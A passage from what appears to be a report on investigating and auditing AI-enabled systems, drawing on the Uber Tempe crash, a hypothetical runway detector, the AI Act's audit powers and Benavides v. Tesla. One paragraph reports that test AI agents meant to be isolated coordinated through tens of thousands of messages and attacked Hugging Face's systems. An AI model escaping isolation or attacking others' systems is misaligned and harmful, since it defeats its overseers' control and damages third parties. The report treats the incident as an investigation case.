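| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
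| 0.02 | No new label | No new prediction | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but its changes of label impaired its path predictions as much as the wrong labels did. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on the label. It gave an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and gave an object labelled "other" no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new.

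A person walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. Software can predict this from two positions recorded a second apart, but not from one. Each time the label changed, until 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had only one position, so it predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was, outside the car's lane. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or bicycle. It did not predict that she would enter the Volvo's path until the last 1.5 seconds, when she was already entering the car's lane.

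Investigators could explain these predictions because the written design included the rule for discarding positions. They did not explain in their report why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and noted only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system.

### The delay before braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the second passed, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether.

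A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay was only partly to blame for the death. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If the software had started braking then, within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking could increase only slowly. Uber later removed the delay and raised to 20 m/s³ the limit on how quickly braking could increase. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

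### What investigators could have learned from video alone

The car's forward-facing video shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, police returned at the same hour with the same car and an officer in dark clothing holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see the one with the bicycle from 194 metres away. The Board's investigators, who attended the test, found the street much better lit than it looks in the video. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

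| Finding | Evidence that established it | What video and the car's speed would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The operator looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | Video from inside the car | The same |
| A television programme was streaming on her phone | The streaming company's records | That she was looking at something out of view |
| She was not using the car's tablet, as she had told investigators | The tablet's log | Nothing either way |
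| An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian in time | The visit to the site and the recorded positions | That she appeared too late |
| The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | The software's internal outputs | That it probably never detected her |
| The label kept changing, which erased her previous positions | Internal outputs and the design | Nothing |
| The software held back the brakes | Internal outputs and the design | That it had not recognised any danger |
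| The car was slowing slightly for a planned right turn | The software's driving plan | That it had begun to react to her |

The car's sensors had detected her in time. Without the internal outputs, investigators would probably have concluded that the sensors missed her, and might have recommended better ones.

Most of this evidence came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company supplied a summary of the data and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor recordings. The group responsible for that report consisted of an investigator, a representative from Uber and a representative from Volvo. The Volvo's own control modules separately recorded a few seconds of the car's movements, which matched Uber's record. The modules held no labels, so they could not confirm the labels in Uber's log, which mattered most. Uber had little reason to invent such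 an unflattering record, but investigators should be more cautious when a log clears the company that kept it.

### The operator and the company

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the car's first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

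The Board called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had also made her lapse more likely and more dangerous:

- In autumn 2017 it replaced two-person crews with a single operator, who had to watch the road and also report unusual events on a tablet.
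- It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though the reviews it did carry out had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.
- It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other.
- It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of doing so.
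- It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Investigators learned about the company's failings mainly from interviews, policies and staff records. They could not have learned from the software's log that Uber had removed the second operator.

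### A method for the missed fire truck

The runway investigator could work the same way, moving from the record of events to the model and then to the people who built and used it. The results in steps 4 to 6 are invented.

1. Align the clocks of the detector, ground radar, tower display and voice recorder. Small gaps can remain even in a good record. In Tempe, a communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.
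2. Reconstruct the inputs and outputs of each part of the system. For the fire truck, these are the 400 frames, the score for each, the alarm log and the controller's screen.
3. Replay the frames on the same model version, under the technical conditions described earlier. The best score is again 0.55.
4. Change one factor at a time. Recolouring the truck gives 0.57, and brightening the whole frame gives 0.56. Replacing the truck's reflection in the water with plain wet asphalt gives 0.79, which is enough for an alarm.
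5. Test similar cases. The detector misses 120 of 200 other vehicles with strong reflections, but only 6 of 200 on wet asphalt without them, so the fault isn't peculiar to this truck.
6. Look beyond the model to its design and the organisations around it. The developer had to collect 400 training frames of a wet runway at dawn and did so, but 397 of them show an empty runway. The requirement counted frames and did not mention vehicles, and the reviewer only checked the total.

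If the investigator stopped after step 5, the developer would probably add pictures of reflections and retrain the model. A similar requirement might then leave the pictures of snow or dusk without vehicles too. The investigator also needs steps 4 and 5 to reach step 6 efficiently, because there may be thousands of requirements and the experiments indicate which one to read.

### Would the accident still have happened?

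Investigators can replay an event with one change to see how the output would have differed. It is harder to establish that the change would have prevented the accident, because a different output can change everything the system senses afterwards.

When the Board's investigators asked what difference Uber's later improvements would have made, the company ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

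The recognition is the firmer part of this result because the new software processed the same data as the old software. Once the car brakes, the recording no longer applies, because the car would have been farther back, with a different view of the pedestrian, and she might have walked on, stopped or run. From then on, engineers have to simulate the inputs, so the answer depends on their assumptions.

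Volvo made such assumptions when it simulated what its switched-off safety system would have done. Its engineers assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Across 20 combinations of speed and angle, automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Nobody knows how likely each combination was, so this result does not mean that she had an 85 percent chance of escaping injury. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, which supports Volvo's result without assuming perfect sensors.

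Uber's test had two further weaknesses. The newer software differed from the old in several ways, so the test could not show which change caused the different result. Uber's engineers also had six months to study the crash before the test, so success in that one case is weak evidence that the software would recognise other pedestrians.

Counterfactual replay is more reliable for the runway detector because its camera is fixed. A higher score on one frame would not have changed the next frame, at least until the controller acted on the warning, so an investigator can replay all 40 seconds and establish when a corrected model would have raised the alarm. The investigator cannot determine from the replay whether the controller would have noticed the alarm and radioed the truck in time.

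A counterfactual also can't rank causes. An attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the death in Tempe or made the impact less severe. According to Uber, the newer software would have prevented it too. Calling one of these missing safeguards the probable cause and the others contributing causes is a judgement about responsibility and prevention.

### Does studying the model hide the organisation?

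In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that investigators who focus on technical components cannot explain accidents involving AI. He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. Investigators who trace a chain of events back to a "root cause" tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's error. Hindsight makes this worse because they can see what the operator should have done and easily forget what seemed reasonable at the time.

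Dobbe recommends asking which constraints should have kept the system safe and who was responsible for enforcing them. His example is a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway and the driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The Board found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and that its design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. A suitable constraint would prevent the system from operating where traffic can cross, unless it can detect that traffic.

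He also writes that a controller, human or automated, needs four things to control a process safely: a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe the process and an adequate model of how it behaves. Uber's operator had a goal and could brake. But she could not observe that the software was holding back the brakes, and dozens of uneventful trips had given her a misleading idea of how it would behave. These two gaps suggest changes that would also protect a more careful operator, though they do not excuse her watching television.

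A system can also cause harm when every component works as designed, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an investigator who looked only for broken parts would have found none.

The argument is right about where investigations should end, but investigators still need the details of the component. Kroll and colleagues describe good component properties as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They recall physicist Richard Feynman's demonstration that a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger would fail in the cold. The deeper question was why NASA had accepted a risk that some of its staff and contractors knew about, but investigators had to identify the seal before they could ask who had known of the risk. In Tempe, the log of changing labels led to a similar question about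 why Uber had used city streets to test software that could not anticipate someone crossing between junctions.

Safety engineers already have methods for both levels. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them as complementary. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part or step can fail and scores their severity, likelihood and chance of detection. System theoretic process analysis maps who controls what and identifies unsafe actions, including actions that come too late or not at all. For the runway, the first method might show that a reflection can lower the score, and the second that a controller can clear an aircraft to land because the screen is blank. Both methods were developed to find hazards before an accident, but an investigator can ask the same questions afterwards.

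Dobbe's criticism applies only partly to the Tempe report. The report identifies the operator as the main cause, which is the emphasis he criticises, but none of its six recommendations concerns her or the classifier. Four are for companies to submit safety plans or assessments and for authorities to evaluate them. A fifth is for an association of state vehicle authorities to encourage similar checks elsewhere, and the last is for Uber to complete a safety management system.

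### The ethical black box

Cars on sale usually record much less than Uber's test car did. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the Board recommended that US regulators define the data needed to understand what an automated control system was doing before a crash.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar remedy for robots, an "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would store all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that checks its actions against ethical rules. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues developed the idea into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, movements and control decisions.

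*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicts that an investigator could use the recorded states to discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the governor follows written rules, since the investigator can read which rule applied. It is too optimistic for a learned component, whose internal states are thousands or millions of numbers with no agreed meaning. Investigators could likewise use Uber's log to follow every consequence of the label "vehicle", but not to learn why the software had assigned it. A recorder for learned components should therefore also keep everything needed to replay the decision.

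Winfield's group has also tested how people would use such a record. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which one volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the injured person and witnesses, then compared the testimony with the black box data to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. The exercise was one of a series in RoboTIPS, a research project on investigating accidents with social robots.

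Staged accidents are useful because the organisers know the true sequence of events and can check the investigators' account against it. Researchers could measure the value of the recorder by giving two groups of investigators the same testimony and only one group the black box data. They would also need unscripted accidents, because a scripted robot fails in a way its designers already understand.

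### Investigation without blame

Investigators need companies and witnesses to cooperate, and aviation encourages this by separating safety from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also protects records such as witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. States should not release them for other purposes unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Robot researchers have looked to the same model, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites Annex 13.

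The Board follows a similar principle for all forms of transport. US regulations define its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and a statute bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the Tempe investigation. Uber supplied data on the whole trip, its records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and the results of its own simulation. A company that expected a jury to read the Board's conclusions would have good reason to supply only what the law required. Cruise, by contrast, dealt with agencies that could fine it or suspend its permits, although this does not excuse what it left out.

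The protection covers only the investigation, so courts and prosecutors can still gather their own evidence. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The Board also used streaming records that the police had obtained in its safety investigation. Promising a no-blame investigation is therefore probably a more reliable way to get data from companies than to get individuals to speak candidly.

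A careless company can still face consequences after an investigation that doesn't assign blame. The Board criticised Uber's safety culture publicly and in detail, which companies want to avoid, and courts can still use the underlying records.

The fire truck incident would probably not qualify for an official investigation, because no aircraft came close to hitting the truck. Annex 13 requires states to investigate accidents and serious incidents, and leaves lesser events mostly to their discretion. The airport would then have to investigate its own detector, without an official investigator's legal powers. Whether the developer handed over the model and its training frames would depend largely on the airport's purchase contract.

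## What access do outside auditors need, and who can refuse it?

Suppose the airport asks an outside auditor, independent of both it and the developer, to find out why the detector missed the fire truck. If the purchase contract does not mention audits, the developer can hand over a test report and refuse everything else. A regulator or a court could get far more from the developer, and a university researcher would probably get less.

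### What each outsider may demand

| Outsider | Where the right to access comes from | What the outsider may demand | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | The law under which it approves products | Documents, data and tests that bear on the approval | No approval |
| Market regulator, which polices products on sale | Legislation | Documents and data, and source code under conditions | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |
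| Contracted auditor | The contract | Whatever the contract lists | An incomplete audit, or none |
| Court expert | The court's rules on disclosure | Evidence relevant to the dispute, through the court or the party that hired the expert | An order to pay costs or, in extreme cases, judgment for the other side |
| Independent researcher | Usually nowhere | Nothing beyond what the public can obtain | Usually nothing |

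*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches types of auditor with the access they typically have. Black-box access means submitting inputs and observing outputs, white-box access includes the model's internals, and grey-box access lies in between. Outside researchers, civil-society groups and users typically have black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. A company's own teams have white-box access, so those with the most access tend to be the least independent of the developer.

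Both the organisation under audit and its suppliers can refuse access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose outside partners had supplied some of its training data and models. This limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. The airport could likewise welcome an audit but have only its own logs to offer, because the developer holds the weights and a subcontractor holds the training frames.

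### The AI Act's powers and EASA's questions

Article 74 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market regulators full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. This access can be remote and is limited to what the regulator needs for its task. The regulator can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, and has either exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

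Annex VII describes how a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products, assesses a provider's quality management and technical documentation. The notified body gets the same access to the data sets and may ask for more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain the trained model and its parameters, subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

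A learned component's parameters are more useful to an auditor than its source code. The detector's code shows how it resizes a frame and connects the layers of its network, but nobody could compute the fire truck's score of 0.55 from the code alone. Article 74 mentions source code and not parameters, so a provider might argue that a regulator has a weaker claim to the model than a certifier. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, would give the regulator a good answer, because it separately allows the regulator to demand access to software embedded in a product, and to obtain samples and reverse-engineer them. The argument could still delay an inquiry by months.

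Annex VII covers fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Act lets providers assess most systems that are high-risk because of their use themselves, without a notified body. Certain biometric systems are the main exception. For regulated products such as medical devices, the notified body that certifies the product gains the Annex VII rights to data, tests and, as a last resort, the model. A provider that answers a regulator's or notified body's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover.

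None of these powers applies directly to the runway detector, since aviation has its own law. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities raises audit access, including what may need independent assessment, only as a question for each authority to settle. The paper also recommends early, non-binding technical discussions in which applicants would describe the system's purpose and limits, the source of its data, the test evidence and the plans for monitoring it.

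An aviation authority can secure a right of access by making access a condition of approval. It has the most leverage before the detector enters service, when it can withhold approval. Afterwards, if the developer refuses to hand over the training frames, the authority may have to choose between accepting the refusal and suspending a system that controllers rely on.

### Five grades of access

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) distinguishes information that developers disclose from experiments that auditors run on a system once they have access to it. An auditor who is given only the developer's information must trust that it is correct, whereas an experiment can show that it is wrong. The table applies this distinction to the missed fire truck.

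| Access | A fault it can reveal | A fault it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | The developer never tested the detector on vehicles with strong reflections | The developer ran a test badly or reported it wrongly |
| Queries to the model | The detector misses vehicles with strong reflections | The airport is running a different version from the one the auditor queried |
| Logs | The truck scored below 0.7 for 40 seconds, so no alarm appeared | Why the scores were low |
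| Weights and training data | Of the 400 wet-runway training frames, 397 show no vehicle | Managers knew about earlier misses and kept the detector running |
| Staff interviews | The reviewer counted the training frames without looking at them | A fault that nobody on the staff has noticed |

An auditor with one kind of access may still need the others. For example, an auditor who has the weights but no logs doesn't know which frames to replay.

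Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe the limits of query-only access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Queries sample a model's behaviour without giving a general understanding of it. With queries alone, an auditor cannot test a system's parts separately, the results can mislead, and explanation methods are often unreliable. An auditor who finds a fault also learns little about how to correct it.

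Suppose an auditor submits 3,000 frames of vehicles on wet mornings and the detector misses none. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for frames chosen in the same way. If none of the 3,000 vehicles had a strong reflection, the test would not have predicted that the detector would miss the fire truck.

Searching for dangerous inputs is also slower without the weights. To check whether a slight change to a frame could hide a truck, an auditor can use the gradient of the score, which a computer with the weights can calculate for every number in the frame in one backward pass through the network. An auditor who can only query the network would need 6.2 million runs to change each number separately, which would take about a week at ten frames a second. Better query methods need far fewer runs, but they only approximate the gradient.

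A company can also prepare for tests it knows about. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's "dieselgate", in which cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The runway auditor should therefore check that the model answering the queries has the same hash as the one installed at the airport.

Query access is enough for some of the most informative experiments. An auditor without the weights could replace the truck's reflection with plain wet asphalt and see the score rise to 0.79. Having the weights is useful mainly because it allows stronger experiments, such as the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues used on heat maps, which requires the tester to overwrite the weights.

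Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, code, training data and internal test results. This would have been the most useful kind in the fire truck case, since anyone can look through 400 frames and see that almost all of them are empty. If the developer would release either the weights or the training frames but not both, the auditor should probably ask for the frames.

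Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had. A finding of no faults is much stronger evidence from an auditor who spent a month with the training data than from one who read a summary.

### How independent are audits in practice?

In *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose that independent auditors of highly automated systems examine the risk assessment made before deployment, the audit trail kept during operation, and compliance with local requirements. An auditor can compare the audit trail with the risk assessment. If the assessment assumed the system would miss one vehicle in 100 and the trail shows that it missed three of 12 in a fortnight, the auditor has reason to ask for more information.

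Davis and colleagues found few audits in the research literature of how AI components work with one another and their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and reviewed 58 on the subject. About two thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three quarters relied on internal auditing, only a quarter discussed involving suppliers, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard. Access strongly influenced how the audits were designed. For instance, external auditors of a hiring platform examined only one product because they could not get access to other tools.

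The review covers mainly academic work found by late 2024, so it may underrepresent commercial audits, and it does not measure how often developers refuse access. Its comparison with aerospace is more informative. Aerospace audits require independent external auditors, a traceable process based on a standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. Davis and colleagues criticise DeGrave and colleagues' study of melanoma classifiers for measuring the models and not the systems around them. An audit of only the runway detector's model would likewise miss a display that hid the alarm behind another window.

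Aerospace audits do not guarantee safety either. Davis and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as failures of system integration. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors.

Outsiders sometimes get access to detailed records after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have established this by querying the model afterwards, because the findings depended on what the agents had written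 at the time. Reviewers still need a second source to check that such records are complete. They could use Hugging Face's server logs to confirm what reached its systems, but not what the agents wrote to one another.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He later said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. While he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

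The car's Autopilot computer packaged the crash data into what Tesla calls a snapshot and sent it to the company. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video" of what the car detected and planned to do. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car marked its own copy for deletion after the upload, which is standard practice for Teslas.

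About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's media computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. A forensic engineer testified for the plaintiffs that switching on the computer could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that would put the snapshot at risk.

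Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and from May 2023 the plaintiffs asked the company for the crash data and an augmented video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's account of its search. Staff found the forward camera's video and some diagnostic logs. They searched for the snapshot using the identifiers for the car's Autopilot computer and for the trip, found nothing, and concluded the car had never sent it. In May 2024, Tesla told the court it had already produced all the log data it had.

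That summer, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol and sought help from a self-described hacker who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He strongly objected, and the two sides eventually agreed to let him extract the data himself. In October he opened a forensic copy on his laptop and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

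Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers from the start. It called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. The plaintiffs called the failure deliberate and asked the court either to decide the case in their favour or to treat Autopilot as defective without further proof. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally but ordered it to reimburse the cost of recovering the data.

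In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla is asking the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which three other organisations joined, supports Tesla. The estate and Angulo answered in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a driver misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla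 Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

### When only the manufacturer can read the record

Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, those distances correspond to 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also argued that radar data, which Tesla had produced late, would show that the car detected the SUV from more than 107 metres away, or nearly four seconds before impact.

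Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data proved the driver could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had planned a path straight through the parked vehicle and had not warned the driver that the road was ending. The camera's video does not show what the car recognised, so jurors could not have weighed these arguments properly with the video alone.

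When a company reports that it has no record of an event, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the record never existed, somebody deleted it, or the company searched in the wrong place. The plaintiffs could find out only because the police had kept the computers for five years and somebody outside Tesla knew how to decode them. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's system splits each snapshot into files and spreads them across its servers, so someone could have deleted that copy even though the data survived, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone did.

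Investigators had faced the same difficulty before. Fortune (2018) reported that after a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier in California, the car's data was in a proprietary format that only Tesla could access. US crash investigators therefore needed the company's help to read it. The hacker in the Benavides case says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

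Exclusive control can hurt the manufacturer too. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing partly that the court had wrongly admitted evidence about the data. If the police had received a readable copy in 2019, Tesla would have avoided the dispute and could have used the data in its defence from the start.

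Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim, and can require that the evidence be understandable. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This gives manufacturers a reason to search carefully, but an injured person could win on the presumption without anyone learning why the product failed, which would still require the data and a way to read it.

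### Reasons for refusing access, and possible remedies

Developers often refuse access to protect trade secrets. The runway developer may have spent years collecting its training frames and may fear that an auditor will show them to a competitor. That is a good reason not to publish the frames, but it hardly justifies withholding them from an auditor bound to secrecy. Davis and colleagues note that other industries allow audits even though they also have intellectual property to protect. They cite a medical-device auditing programme that gives regulators full access.

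As a remedy, Casper and colleagues propose combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor might run experiments on the weights through a controlled interface, work in a secure room, or accept legal liability for leaks. If access is supervised, the developer may see which tests the auditor runs and prepare for them next time. The auditor should therefore bring test frames that the developer has never seen and replace them for the next audit.

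Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing hospital data than runway data. An auditor of a diagnostic system may need thousands of patients' scans, whereas most runway frames show vehicles and asphalt. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, expects privacy law and intellectual property rights to limit auditors' access. One remedy is for the hospital to run the auditor's software on its own computers and release only the results, after checking that they identify nobody. The auditor then has to trust the hospital to run the software on all the scans, and should be able to inspect a random sample in person.

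Security is the best reason for restricting access to the weights. A saboteur who had them could compute which markings on a vehicle would hide it from the detector. This is a reason to limit copying and publication, but a certifier can examine the weights in a locked room without taking a copy. The auditor can also delay publishing a weakness until the developer has corrected it or a fixed deadline has passed.

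Some auditors may lack the skills to use the access they get. More than half of the documents in Davis and colleagues' review did not define an auditor's role, and those that used the word "auditor" rarely specified qualifications. Third-party auditors under US aviation certification must complete training in AS9100, the industry's quality management standard. One remedy is to combine expertise. In a radiology audit that Davis and colleagues describe, a radiologist and a data scientist reviewed every case in which the AI had failed. A controller and a machine-learning engineer could do the same with the runway frames.

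Competent auditors can still disagree if nobody has defined what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because of its false positives, while its developer defended it using another measure of fairness. Auditors and developers should therefore agree on the criteria before testing begins. Auditors should also be free to add their own tests, as Benbouzid and colleagues recommend, because the developer's criteria may omit the fault that matters.

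Payment is harder to fix. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract, and may accept a refusal of access without protest. Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that financial audits primarily serve to produce comfort. Safety auditors also rely on the active cooperation of the companies they audit, and often struggle to get the evidence they need.

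The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but providers usually choose the notified body and pay its fees. Oversight would be stronger if the aviation authority appointed the runway auditor and collected the fee from the developer, because the developer could no longer replace an auditor who asked to see the training frames. The authority could also bar the auditor from selling advice to that developer and publish every refusal of access with the developer's reasons. This would cost more than a private contract and could slow approvals. The extra cost would be easiest to justify for systems that can kill people.

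## How can these needs be written as requirements and tested?

The airport could have settled the outside auditor's access in its purchase contract for the detector. A clause that said only "the system shall be explainable" would not have helped, because nobody could have proved that the developer had broken it.

### Why "the system shall be explainable" cannot be tested

Suppose both parties test the clause on the 06:42 alarm. The developer gives one of its engineers an afternoon to study a heat map. The engineer works out that a puddle raised the score, so the developer reports a pass. The airport shows the same map to a controller for ten seconds. The controller can't interpret it, so the airport reports a failure. Both tests are fair because the clause doesn't specify who has to understand the output or how quickly.

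According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system can only be explainable in certain respects and to a certain target group. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand a particular matter, in a given context and for a given goal. It also proposes adding correctness to the definition. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the requirement with a fluent but incorrect explanation, provided the reader found it convincing.

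A requirement can also be too specific. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, want explainability requirements to cover who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it. A requirement that leaves too much open leads developers to build inconsistent features that are hard to validate, while one that fixes too much may be impossible to meet. A contract could require an Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline on the tower screen, and anyone could check that the map was there, but it would not help the controller.

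Obaidi and colleagues turned their advice into a tool for writing requirements. Six requirements engineers took 23.5 percent less time to write requirements with it, and 18 software developers found no significant difference in quality between these requirements and ones written by hand. The requirements were based on app reviews, and the study did not measure whether they led to better explanations for anyone.

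### A form that can be tested

A testable requirement specifies an examiner, a question, the evidence supplied, a time limit, a required success rate and a test. The table gives three such requirements for the runway, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| | Controller | Incident team | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | A qualified tower controller | The airport's duty team, without a machine-learning specialist | An investigator independent of the developer, with a machine-learning specialist |
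| Question | Is there a vehicle on the runway? | At which stage did the fault arise, and which other installations run the same version? | What in the scene or the training data caused the wrong score? |
| Evidence supplied | The warning, the enlarged camera picture, the ground radar and the view from the window | The logs, the recorded frames, a replay tool and the list of installations | The full record, the model as installed, matching hardware and the training frames |
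| Time limit | 10 seconds | 60 minutes | 20 working days |
| Required success rate | 99 percent with a vehicle present, 80 percent with the runway empty | 80 percent | Score reproduced for 99 percent of frames, and cause found in four exercises out of five |
| Test | 600 simulator trials, half with an empty runway | 22 drills with at most one failure | Replay of 300 frames chosen by the investigator, and five exercises with a known cause |

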